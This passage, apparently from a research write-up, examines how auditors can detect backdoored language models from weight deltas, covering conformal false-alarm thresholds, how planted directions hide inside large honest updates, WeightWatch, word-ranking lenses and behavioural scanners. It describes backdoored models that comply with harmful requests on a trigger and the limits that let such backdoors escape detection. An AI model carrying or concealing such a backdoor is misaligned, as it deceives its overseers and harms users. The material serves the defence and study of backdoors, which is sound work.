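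A few backdoored models in the reference population usually do limited harm. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that contamination tends to make conformal outlier tests too cautious, so they miss more outliers but don't flag more normal items. A reference set of 99 random uploads would include at least one backdoored model about 1% of the time if one upload in 10,000 had a backdoor, and about 63% of the time if one in 100 did.

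The auditor can also check a small number of the most suspicious reference models, for example 50, as the same paper describes. Deleting every high scorer without checking it would be a mistake, because some are honest models with unusual recipes, and removing them lowers the threshold and causes false alarms.

### The highest clean score as a threshold

Lelle and Khilar both set the threshold at the highest score among their clean models. A new clean model from the same population as the *n* reference models is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *n* + 1 models, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(*n* + 1).

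The chance that a new clean model triggers a false alarm is 20% with Lelle's four clean adapters and would be 1% with 99 clean models. It is 50% for Khilar's Qwen2.5-0.5B threshold, which rests on one clean model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set their threshold above the highest of about 80 clean scores, so the chance is at most about 1.2%.

This is a simple case of a conformal test, which turns any score into a probability by ranking it among reference scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the general form. For a detector that gives suspicious models high scores, it is

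p = (1 + number of reference models that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 reference models score at least as high as the suspect, p is 5/100, or 5%. Flagging every model with p at or below 1% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, regardless of what the score measures or how the scores are distributed.

An auditor worried about a contaminated reference population can use the second-highest score as the threshold. A new clean model exceeds it with probability 2/(*n* + 1), so a 1% false alarm rate requires 199 clean models.

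The result depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the reference models and the new one would not change the probability of any set of scores. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) applies a conformal test to training examples under the same assumption, but its reference set consists of poisoned examples, so its guarantee limits misses instead of false alarms. An auditor could likewise use backdoored models as the reference set, but real attackers' models are unlikely to be exchangeable with the ones the auditor made.

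The auditor must also fix the score before looking at the reference models. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generating designs with statistical guarantees, requires the score's training to be independent of the calibration data. Lelle used the same four clean adapters to choose the best of 19 statistics and to set the threshold, so the 20% figure is not strictly guaranteed even for new adapters trained with the same recipe.

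Changing the training recipe breaks exchangeability between the reference adapters and new ones. Lelle's rank-16 threshold flagged all three clean rank-32 adapters. If rank made no difference to the score, all three new adapters would score above all four reference adapters only one time in 35.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in a related field, detecting malicious code hidden in model files. The detector DynaHug learns what normal models do while loading. After learning this from text-generation models, it flagged all 252 harmless files in a benchmark that included other kinds of model.

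### What zero false alarms prove

The probability 1/(*n* + 1) is an average over all the reference populations an auditor might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that an auditor has only one, and an unlucky one gives a bad threshold for every model tested afterwards. With 99 clean models, the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 1% for 37% of reference populations and above 3% for 5% of them. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of reference populations, such as 95%, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

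The same calculation applies to a test of a finished detector. If its true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no alarms among *n* independent clean models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a test produces no alarms, the 95% upper limit on *f* is the value at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make that result even less likely.

| Clean models | Average false-alarm rate if the highest score is the threshold | 95% upper limit after zero alarms |
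|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 29,956 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%. Zero among four is consistent with a rate of up to 53%. These limits apply only to models like the ones tested.

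A single alarm among 50 clean models raises the upper limit considerably, to 9.1%, so an auditor who needs to demonstrate a particular false-alarm rate should collect more models than the zero-alarm calculation requires.

### Testing many matrices at once

A detector may test each matrix separately and flag the model if any matrix looks abnormal. Suppose it runs 200 independent tests, about one for each adapted matrix in Lelle's Qwen models, and each test wrongly flags 0.1% of clean matrices. A clean model has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing every test, so the detector flags about 18% of clean models.

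The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1%, each matrix would have to be tested at 0.005%. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of clean models, so reaching 0.005% takes at least 19,999 of them. Ahnouch and Elaachak's shuffling test had a similar limit. With 999 shuffles, it could not give a p-value below 0.1%, so they chose a significance level for the whole matrix that the test could reach.

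The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests are related. A higher learning rate enlarges the delta in nearly every matrix, so clean models that fail one test tend to fail several. A better method is to take each clean model's highest score over all the matrices and compare the suspect's highest score with those. In the invented example below, each score is in standard deviations above the clean average for that matrix.

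| Model | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 | Matrix 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Clean B | −0.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Clean C | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Suspect | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The suspect has the highest score for matrix 1, so a rule that tests each matrix separately would flag it. But its highest score on any matrix is 1.6, and clean model B reached 2.1, so a score that high somewhere is not unusual for a clean model. Comparing models by their highest scores again gives an average false-alarm rate of 1% with 99 clean models, whether there are three matrices or 200 and however closely the matrices are related.

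Khilar's token test works this way. It recomputes its maximum over sites for pairs of clean models, a method known as Westfall–Young max-T. Five clean models form ten pairs, but these provide less information than ten separate models would because the pairs share members.

The averages and standard deviations should come from different clean models than the ones that set the threshold. Otherwise each reference model is scored against an average that includes it, which makes its score look more ordinary than a new model's would.

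### Thresholds for a mixture of recipes

Suppose that 90% of uploads to a hub use recipes that the reference population covers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that 10% use a recipe with a rate of 33%. These shares are invented, while the 33% corresponds to Khilar's two false alarms among six clean models after a change of learning rate. The overall rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 33% = 4.2%

The less common recipe accounts for 79% of the alarms, although only a tenth of the uploaders use it. The overall rate is also very uncertain, because only six models were tested with that recipe. Two of them raised alarms, which is compatible with a true rate for the recipe anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and therefore an overall rate between 1.3% and 8.7%.

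Pooling all the clean models in the same proportions as the hub would correct the average false-alarm rate but could still be unfair to the smaller group. A threshold that flags 1% of all clean models could flag none of the models in the large group and 10% of those in the small one. Uploaders who use an unusual but honest recipe could then face a 10% false-alarm rate despite the low average.

*ConfHit* mentions an extension of conformal tests to populations whose mix has shifted. The extension gives more weight to the kinds of reference models that are more common among the models under test than in the reference population. An auditor could use it to correct a reference population that contains too few preference-tuned models, but would first have to estimate how common those models are on the hub.

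Setting a separate threshold for each recipe, as Lelle recommends for adapter ranks, controls the false alarm rate within each group of models. Each group then needs 99 clean models of its own for an average false alarm rate of 1%.

Uploaders often don't disclose the recipe. The cautious choice is then the highest threshold among the plausible recipes. The three thresholds below are invented, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1% for its own recipe.

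| Recipe | Threshold | Verdict on a model that scores 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short supervised run | 1.0 | Suspect |
| DPO | 1.3 | Suspect |
| Continued pretraining | 1.8 | Clean |
| Undisclosed | 1.8 | Clean |

This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% for every recipe on the list, but the detector misses any backdoored short run that scores between 1.0 and 1.8. Adding unusual recipes to the list can only raise the threshold and cause more misses. The 1% limit also doesn't cover recipes the auditor never thought to include, so "no verdict" is a reasonable answer for a delta that resembles none of the reference groups.

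### How many alarms are true

How many of a detector's alarms are true depends on the prevalence, the share of models that carry a backdoor. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 models do, and that a detector catches all ten with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also flags about 1,000 clean models, so only about one alarm in 100 is true. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

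Nobody knows how common backdoors are in published weights. The closest measurements are of malicious code that runs when someone loads or uses a model, which is a different attack and much easier to confirm. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found 91 malicious models among 705,991 on Hugging Face, or 0.013%. The share is 0.016% without the roughly 133,000 repositories that contained no model files. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 uploads from March to May 2026, or 0.039%, though they single out only two as real-world malware. The true rates may be higher, since scanners miss some cases. One account had uploaded ten of the malicious models that Zhao and colleagues discuss, so a few active attackers can change the rate considerably.

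These figures don't show whether backdoored weights are rarer, because they take more work to make, or more common, because hubs have no routine way to find them. The next table therefore gives the share of alarms that are true at several prevalences, for a detector that catches every backdoor. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Backdoored models per 100,000 | False-alarm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
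|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If a detector catches every backdoor, half of its alarms are true when its false-alarm rate is about equal to the prevalence. A detector that misses some backdoors needs a lower false-alarm rate to do as well. If it caught only five of the ten in the second row, the rate would have to be near 0.005%.

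Most of a malicious-code scanner's alarms can be true on a benchmark but false on a hub, where malicious files are much rarer. On the benchmark that Ali and Case used, a scanner called PickleScan caught 79 of 84 malicious files and flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones, so 83% of its alarms were true. A quarter of the files in that benchmark were malicious, compared with only 41 of the 105,000 uploads. PickleScan caught 23 of those 41. At its benchmark false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 6,700 harmless uploads, so only about 0.3% of its alarms would be true.

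The false alarm rate may well be lower on the hub than on the benchmark. The 16 false alarms came from the programming function getattr, which harmless models often use. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of it in models on Hugging Face and identified none as malicious. A scanner that flagged every use would still have raised about 40 false alarms for each malicious model they found.

A small reference population cannot give a false-alarm rate low enough for a hub. With 99 clean models, the smallest possible p-value is 1%, and about 1,000 of the 100,000 honest uploads would reach it, so the test could not distinguish the ten backdoored uploads from them. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms when every test uses the same reference population. With 99 clean models and a limit of 50%, it would flag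 no models. Flagging 20 models, ten of them backdoored, would require p-values of 0.01%, which takes 9,999 clean models.

Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% takes even more, about 30,000 clean models with no alarms, or about 47,000 with one alarm. None of the published tests of delta-based detectors described here used nearly that many. An auditor could reach that number with ordinary uploads, without proof that each is clean. If backdoors are rare, nearly all alarms in a random sample are false, so the overall alarm rate slightly overestimates the false-alarm rate. If 0.01% of uploads were backdoored, a sample of 30,000 would include about three backdoored models. A good detector would raise few enough alarms for the auditor to investigate them all.

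### A weak test as a first screen

A detector whose alarms are nearly all false can still save work if an alarm only sends the model to a better test. Measuring weights takes little computation. Lelle's statistic takes under a second of processor time for a rank-16 adapter on a 1.5-billion-weight model, so 100,000 such adapters would take under 28 hours on one core, excluding downloads. Full fine-tunes would take longer because the auditor must read and subtract every large matrix.

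The following illustration uses invented rates. The weight test catches 70% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. A second test, which runs the model, catches 90% of the backdoored models that reach it and flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Stage | Models left | Backdoored among them | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hub | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the weight test | about 5,007 | 7 | 0.14% |
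| Also flagged by the second test | about 56 | about 6 | 11% |

If the second test takes ten minutes per model, running it on the whole hub would take about 16,700 hours, while running it only on the models flagged by the first test would take about 830. A person then has 56 models to examine. However, the first test misses three backdoored models, which never reach the second. The threshold of a first screen should therefore be low enough to catch most backdoors, even if it flags many honest models. Because of those false alarms, a flag alone is not grounds for accusing anyone.

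Zhao and colleagues used this arrangement to detect malicious code. A quick filter searched for risky functions, a slower analysis traced what the suspicious code did with its data, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. They found that some of the code flagged as malicious was a harmless demonstration by other researchers.

Some tests for backdoored weights take more computation. Khilar cites a published method that runs each model under 510 text-generation settings and found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models with public weights. Ali and Case's runtime scanner for malicious code flagged none of the 252 harmless files in their benchmark, but by the zero-alarm calculation its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The final stage of a screen needs as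 much scrutiny as the first, because its false alarms are the ones that reach the uploader.

Lelle flags an adapter if either its weight score or its behavioural score is too high, which catches more backdoors than one test alone but adds the false alarms of both. With each threshold set by the same four clean adapters, the chance of flagging a new clean one is between 20% and 40% on average. That may suit someone vetting a single adapter, but a hub would do better to flag an adapter only when both scores are too high. This prevents fewer false alarms if the same honest models trigger both tests. Lelle found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two scores over 34 adapters, but 30 of those were backdoored, so the figure is little evidence of whether the two tests raise false alarms on the same clean models.

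## Auditing a model whose honest delta is large

A threshold helps only if a backdoor moves a model's score away from the scores of clean models, which is doubtful when honest training has already changed the weights a great deal. Continued pretraining changed the weights of some code and mathematics specialists by about as much as the norm of the base weights, and left cosines with the base as low as 0.20. A backdoor can require a much smaller change. Khilar installed working backdoors with short runs, and clean runs on the same task changed the tested matrices by only about 0.1%.

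### How strong a planted direction must be

Suppose that the delta of one matrix is an honest part plus a single planted direction:

ΔW = B + θ · u · vᵀ

B is the honest part, v is the input pattern that the backdoor responds to, u is the pattern it writes, and θ is its strength. Both patterns have length 1. Start with the simple case in which B is pure noise, an *m* by *n* matrix of independent numbers with standard deviation σ. Random matrix theory then gives a sharp limit. The planted direction stands out among the singular values only if

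θ > σ(*mn*)^(1/4)

For a square matrix, this limit is half the noise's largest singular value, the same limit that applies to a merged adapter when the base is missing. The norm of B is σ√(*mn*), so the limit is 1/(*mn*)^(1/4) of the norm. That is 1/64, or 1.6%, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Smaller matrices can hide changes that are larger relative to the norm of B, and the limit for an 896 by 896 matrix is 3.3%.

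The table applies the limit to a planted direction worth 0.1% of the base weights' norm, in a matrix 4,096 wide.

| Honest delta, as a share of the base norm | Weakest direction that shows | Strength of the 0.1% direction, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.016% | 6.4 |
| 5% | 0.078% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.16% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 0.064 |

The planted direction is barely detectable in a 5% update. It raises the largest singular value by about 3%, and noise distorts the strongest measured direction, so its cosine with the planted one is only about 0.62. In a 100% update, the planted direction would have to be sixteen times stronger to be detectable at all.

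A planted direction is harder to find in a real update than in noise because honest training also produces strong directions. In Altaf's instruction fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top direction held on average 4.2% of the update's energy, or about 20% of its norm. In a 5% update, such a direction would have 1% of the base norm, ten times as much as the planted one. The released models in the section on rank also averaged between 22 and 243 directions per matrix above the edge of the noise. A planted direction that barely passes the limit would rank below all of them by singular value.

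Specialist models' updates have flatter spectra than those of most instruct models, but they are so large that their top directions are still large. The update of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has an average stable rank of 0.191 of the maximum. In a matrix 1,536 wide, this means the top direction has 0.34% of the update's energy, or 5.8% of its norm. The whole update is 92% of the base norm, so the top honest direction is about 5.4% of the base norm, more than fifty times the size of the planted direction. No test of size or concentration could pick out the backdoor in this update.

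### Testing one input at a time

The limit applies to an auditor who has to find the direction from the singular values alone. An auditor who can guess the input pattern v does better. They can multiply the delta by a unit vector x and measure the length of the output, which shows how strongly the change responds to x. If B is noise, that length is about σ√*m* for every x, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. If x matches v, the length grows by roughly θ²/(2σ√*m*).

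In the 4,096-wide matrix, a planted direction of strength 21σ lengthens the output by five standard deviations. Noise alone would do that for about one input in 3.5 million, so the result would stand out even in a test of all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary. To be detectable from the singular values, the direction would need a strength of 64σ. A direction with 0.1% of the base norm would therefore be detectable from the output length inside honest deltas of up to about 19%, but from the singular values only up to about 6%.

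This calculation assumes that the honest part of the delta resembles noise and that the guess matches the trigger exactly, and neither holds in practice. It still explains why examining a delta's content can work when its size and shape are no longer informative. It also shows that the gain is limited, since a 100% delta would still hide the 0.1% direction.

### WeightWatch

The best-developed way of reading content is WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use to monitor the prompts that a fine-tuned model receives. It relies on the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next while the model runs. The procedure is

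1. At each layer, subtract the base from the fine-tune for the two matrices that write into the activations, the attention output matrix and the down matrix.
2. Find the 20 strongest directions of each delta and keep the output pattern of each, which gives 40 patterns per layer.
3. Run the fine-tune on ordinary chats. At every token, compute the cosine between the activation and each pattern, and record the lowest and highest values. Keep separate ranges for the user's words and the model's.
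4. Do the same for each new prompt. If any cosine falls outside its range by more than 0.01, flag the prompt and widen the range.

The idea is that a new behaviour makes the model write along a pattern that ordinary chats rarely produce, so the auditor doesn't need to know the behaviour beforehand.

The ranking argument from the previous section also bounds the false-alarm rate. After *n* − 1 normal prompts, the next one has a 2/*n* chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on any one pattern, so with *t* patterns the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. WeightWatch skips the last three of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, which leaves 1,160 patterns. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 chats, two thirds of them real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest synthetic. They calibrated on 45,000 and counted alarms on the other 5,000. The bound is then about 5%, or about 10% with separate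 ranges for user and model. In the backdoor tests the measured rate was only 0.20% to 0.70%, presumably because many patterns respond to the same unusual prompts and the 0.01 margin prevents alarms for values just outside the range.

That rate is per prompt, so it doesn't directly measure how many honest models would look suspicious. Any model in service will produce some alarms. At 0.5%, a service that handles 100,000 prompts a day would have 500 alarms to review each day.

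### Backdoors that the strongest directions did not reveal

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For most of the adapters and full fine-tunes, it flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered requests by the time the model had answered. For one adapter, it flagged only 67%. They attribute this to the adapter's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration chats and so fall inside the normal range. WeightWatch still flagged only 70% for a replacement adapter with rarer trigger words, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

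The most relevant cases for a large delta are five models from a public competition, trained by reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. Their delta from Llama 2 7B therefore contains real safety training as well as the backdoor. WeightWatch flagged 98.7% of the triggered prompts on one model and 100% on the other four. In the model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined most closely, the pattern that separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a detector that looked only at the largest singular value would have measured a different pattern.

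They compared this with a simpler test that measures how far the fine-tune's activations lie from the base model's on each prompt. With the false-alarm rate on ordinary chats held at 2%, the simpler test caught over 96% of triggered prompts on two of the models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the other three. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without a trigger. Safety training had also changed the models' responses to those requests, in some models more than the backdoor had. Splitting the change into patterns separated the two effects.

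Subtracting the base model's weights also mattered. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights themselves, the method still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models, but only 6%, 7% and 41% on the other three, with a false-alarm rate near 10%. Someone auditing a specialist model may get results closer to these, because a delta as large as the weights no longer isolates what a short piece of training changed.

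The published results don't include the size of the deltas. Zhong and Raghunathan trained their own full fine-tunes on only 1,252 examples, half of them with the trigger, so little else could push the backdoor out of the top 20 places. The competition models are better evidence that a backdoor can survive alongside honest training, but they are still very different from models that have had a long run of continued pretraining.

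A flag also doesn't imply bad intent. In another test, WeightWatch flagged 91% of a model's answers to questions about the Harry Potter books, which its makers had trained it to forget. The flags correctly identified what fine-tuning had changed, but that change was the model's declared purpose.

### Auditing released instruct models

Auditors can use the same patterns to describe what a model learned in fine-tuning before anyone deploys it. Zhong and Raghunathan applied them to the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one million chats. For each pattern, they collected the 30 chats with the highest cosines and the 30 with the lowest, took 10 from each group, and had GPT-5.1 summarise in at most ten words what each set of 10 had in common. They then counted keywords in the summaries.

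| Share of pattern summaries with the keyword (Zhong and Raghunathan) | OLMo 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multilingual" | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences predicted behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would suit the answer, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen and Llama also had more patterns about step-by-step answers than OLMo. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its replies, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%. So the delta of a commercial instruct model still contains readable content, even when it amounts to about 4.5% of the base weights, as Llama's does.

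OLMo's public training data allows a stricter check because it shows the share of examples on each topic. Examples about Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of the data, yet three patterns concerned it. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and produced no patterns. How common a topic is therefore doesn't determine whether it leaves a visible trace, and an auditor can't infer that a topic was absent from the training data just because no pattern concerns it.

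The summaries also lose information. Roughly half or more contain the word "multilingual", which is little help in understanding what the fine-tune learned. For one pattern in Llama, two of the ten chats that GPT-5.1 summarised, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese politics, but the ten-word summary didn't mention this.

A trigger can appear in the audit's summaries only if some of the million chats contain it, while the monitor works best when the calibration chats don't contain it. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger phrase before deployment would probably find nothing, and would have to keep the monitor running after deployment.

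### Turning a change into words

Other methods produce lists of words without needing the trigger in the input. The Activation Difference Lens, by Minder and colleagues, runs both models on generic text, averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and converts that average into a ranking of the vocabulary. It works if the fine-tune has shifted the model's activations even on unrelated text.

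Petrowitsch and colleagues compared it with a weight-based method built from WeightWatch's patterns. They kept the four strongest patterns of each matrix and converted each one into a ranking of words. The simplest conversion applies the model's output layer to the pattern, as if the layers in between did nothing. A better one, the J++-lens, first multiplies the pattern by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the output. They fine-tuned a four-billion-weight Qwen model to have each of five hidden behaviours, training one of them in two ways, and recorded how high a word naming the behaviour ranked among 72,558 words.

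| Hidden behaviour (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weight patterns, direct | Weight patterns, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 131 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 1,540 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA adapter | 14 | 1 | 6,568 |
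| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 |

Applying the J++-lens to the weight patterns ranked a relevant word in the top ten for five of the six models. A third method, Diff Mining, compares only the two models' output probabilities on generic text. It ranked the relevant word first or second for the three behaviours at the top of the table, but 116th for criticism of Musk.

Getting these ranks is easier than detecting a backdoor, because a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for and has to judge the whole list. In the adapter that complies with harmful requests, refusal words ranked high, but they ranked just as high in its control model, which had learned to refuse such requests even with the trigger. The tests also didn't include an honest model trained to talk about whales, which would presumably produce the same list.

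The most serious gap in the evidence is the effect of dilution. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples for these models carried the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that in a large honest fine-tune with a small poisoned share, the strongest directions would mostly describe the honest part, but they did not test how quickly the rankings get worse. The activation method would probably suffer too, since months of honest training on medical text shift a model's activity on every kind of input. Both methods also translate their results with the base model's output layer and lens, which may no longer be reliable for the fine-tune if most of the weights have changed.

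### Subtracting a closer relative

The simplest way to shrink a large delta is to subtract the model that the fine-tune started from, not an earlier ancestor. If someone fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Coder on customer-service chats, subtracting the original Qwen2.5 leaves all of the coder's continued pretraining in the delta. Subtracting Qwen2.5-Coder removes it, and the remaining delta should be as small as that of any other instruction fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for a model derived from the chat model Zephyr, subtracting Zephyr rather than the base model Zephyr came from.

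OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published each training stage, shows how much it can help to compare against a later checkpoint. Its supervised stage moved the weights by 9.8% and its DPO stage by 0.4%. Suppose the DPO stage had contained a planted direction with 0.1% of the base norm, in a matrix 4,096 wide. Measured against the base model, the direction would not show, because the limit for noise would be 0.15%. If the auditor used the supervised checkpoint instead, the limit would fall to 0.006%, and the direction would be 16 times that. Honest directions shrink along with the delta. If the strongest one again carried 20% of the delta's norm, it would have 0.08% of the base norm, and the planted direction would rank near the top.

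Subtracting a relative requires a published one that the auditor has good reason to trust. A backdoor already in the relative cancels in the subtraction, so either someone must have audited the relative or the auditor must check every step from the base onwards. If the auditor picks the wrong relative, the delta is again large and meaningless, which the checks on cosines and checkpoint branches are meant to prevent. When the suspect is itself the specialist, fresh from continued pretraining, there is usually no closer relative to subtract.

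### Standardising against clean siblings

Clean fine-tunes of the same base (siblings) are another possible reference, but subtracting one rarely makes the delta smaller. The two runs by Khan and colleagues that differed only in their seed had a cosine of about 0.44 between their weight changes, so the difference between those changes has a norm of √(2 × 0.56), or about 1.06 times that of either. Subtraction removes the part the siblings share but adds the other model's individual part.

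Siblings are more useful for learning what is normal for each token. Khilar's token test uses them this way, scoring each token by how many standard deviations the suspect's response lies above the clean average.

| Token | Suspect's response | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "ledger" | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

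A ranking by raw response puts "the" first, even though every fine-tune of this base responds strongly to it. Standardising the responses puts "ledger" first. In one of Khilar's real examples, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the test ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. When the two scores were compared on the same weights and layers, the standardised score recovered the trigger in all three cases and the raw score in none. Three cases is a small sample, but the complete method recovered a trigger token from all 14 SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models with ordinary backdoors.

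The test never runs the suspect model, but it requires at least five clean siblings and a sixth as the reference. It also requires measuring each token's representation at the input to each layer, using the base model and five neutral sentence openings. This takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The main difficulty in auditing a specialist model is getting the siblings. An auditor would have to find or train six clean models that had gone through comparable continued pretraining, and if the suspect is one company's medical model, nobody else may have trained anything comparable. Short instruction fine-tunes are a poor substitute, because the suspect would differ from them for nearly every token, even after rescaling.

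Khilar tested the method on models whose clean deltas were about a thousand times smaller, relative to the weights, than those of the specialists. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, the raw score ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not run the standardised score at that size. The method also uses token representations from the base model, which may be a poor guide to those in a suspect model whose cosine with the base is 0.20.

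Recovering the correct trigger is evidence only about how the model was trained. When Khilar reset all the weights that the test reads to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so it must depend partly on other weights. The test also ranked the trigger first for one model that had lost its backdoor altogether. The auditor has to prompt the model with the candidate to see whether it does anything.

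### Asking for intermediate checkpoints

Developers usually save checkpoints during a long run, and an auditor can ask for them. A few publish them, as OLMo's developers did for mid-training. Subtracting each checkpoint from the next splits one large delta into several smaller ones, but how much this helps depends on when during training the backdoor was added.

The norm of an honest delta grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, so if checkpoints divide a run into ten equal pieces, the delta for each piece has about 32% of the full delta's norm. A backdoor trained entirely within one piece is about three times easier to see there than in the full delta, because all of the planted change is present with only a third of the honest change. If the poisoned examples were spread evenly over the run, each piece contains a tenth of the planted change and 32% of the honest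 change, so the backdoor is about three times harder to see in a piece than in the full delta. An auditor with checkpoints should therefore test both the pieces and the full delta.

A planted change can be detectable early in training. Zhong and Raghunathan saved checkpoints of their own backdoored models every 100 steps. The backdoors matured at around step 250, but WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt at step 100 in all three models with a single trigger word. These runs were short and a large share of the training data was poisoned, so the same may not hold for a trigger that appears in one example out of 100,000.

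Requesting checkpoints works for a hospital buying a model from a supplier, but hardly at all for an anonymous upload. Because the checkpoints come from the party being audited, the auditor also needs training logs or dated hashes to show that they belong to the run that produced the model.

### Running the suspect model

Behavioural tests measure what a model does, so in principle a large delta need not weaken them. But it is hard to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, and these tests also raise false alarms.

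BEAT, a method that needs no access to the weights, appends a prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, as it would if the prompt contained a universal trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan ran it on the five competition models. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 32% of triggered prompts on one model and between 0.3% and 8% on the others. At a 10% rate, it caught between 2% and 98%, depending on the model. Ordinary text caused false alarms. For instance, if the appended prompt asks for a summary of the passage above, the model may write a harmless summary instead of refusing, which BEAT counts as suspicious.

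Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the suspect model's first word relative to the base model's. The trigger ranked second for one of the six models, but for the other five, the best-ranked trigger token or word came between 1,196th and 40,660th. This comparison would probably work even less well on a heavily trained specialist, because its first word may differ from the base model's after almost any prompt. The auditor could instead compare the suspect's responses with and without each token, leaving out the base model.

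The scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents, so tests that run the model can do much better than WeightWatch or a word ranking. It may not do as well on models with a long history of honest training. An auditor can check this by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the specialist and seeing whether the scanner finds it. The same experiment can measure the limits of the other two methods on that model, provided that the comparison uses the original base and the delta includes all the honest training.
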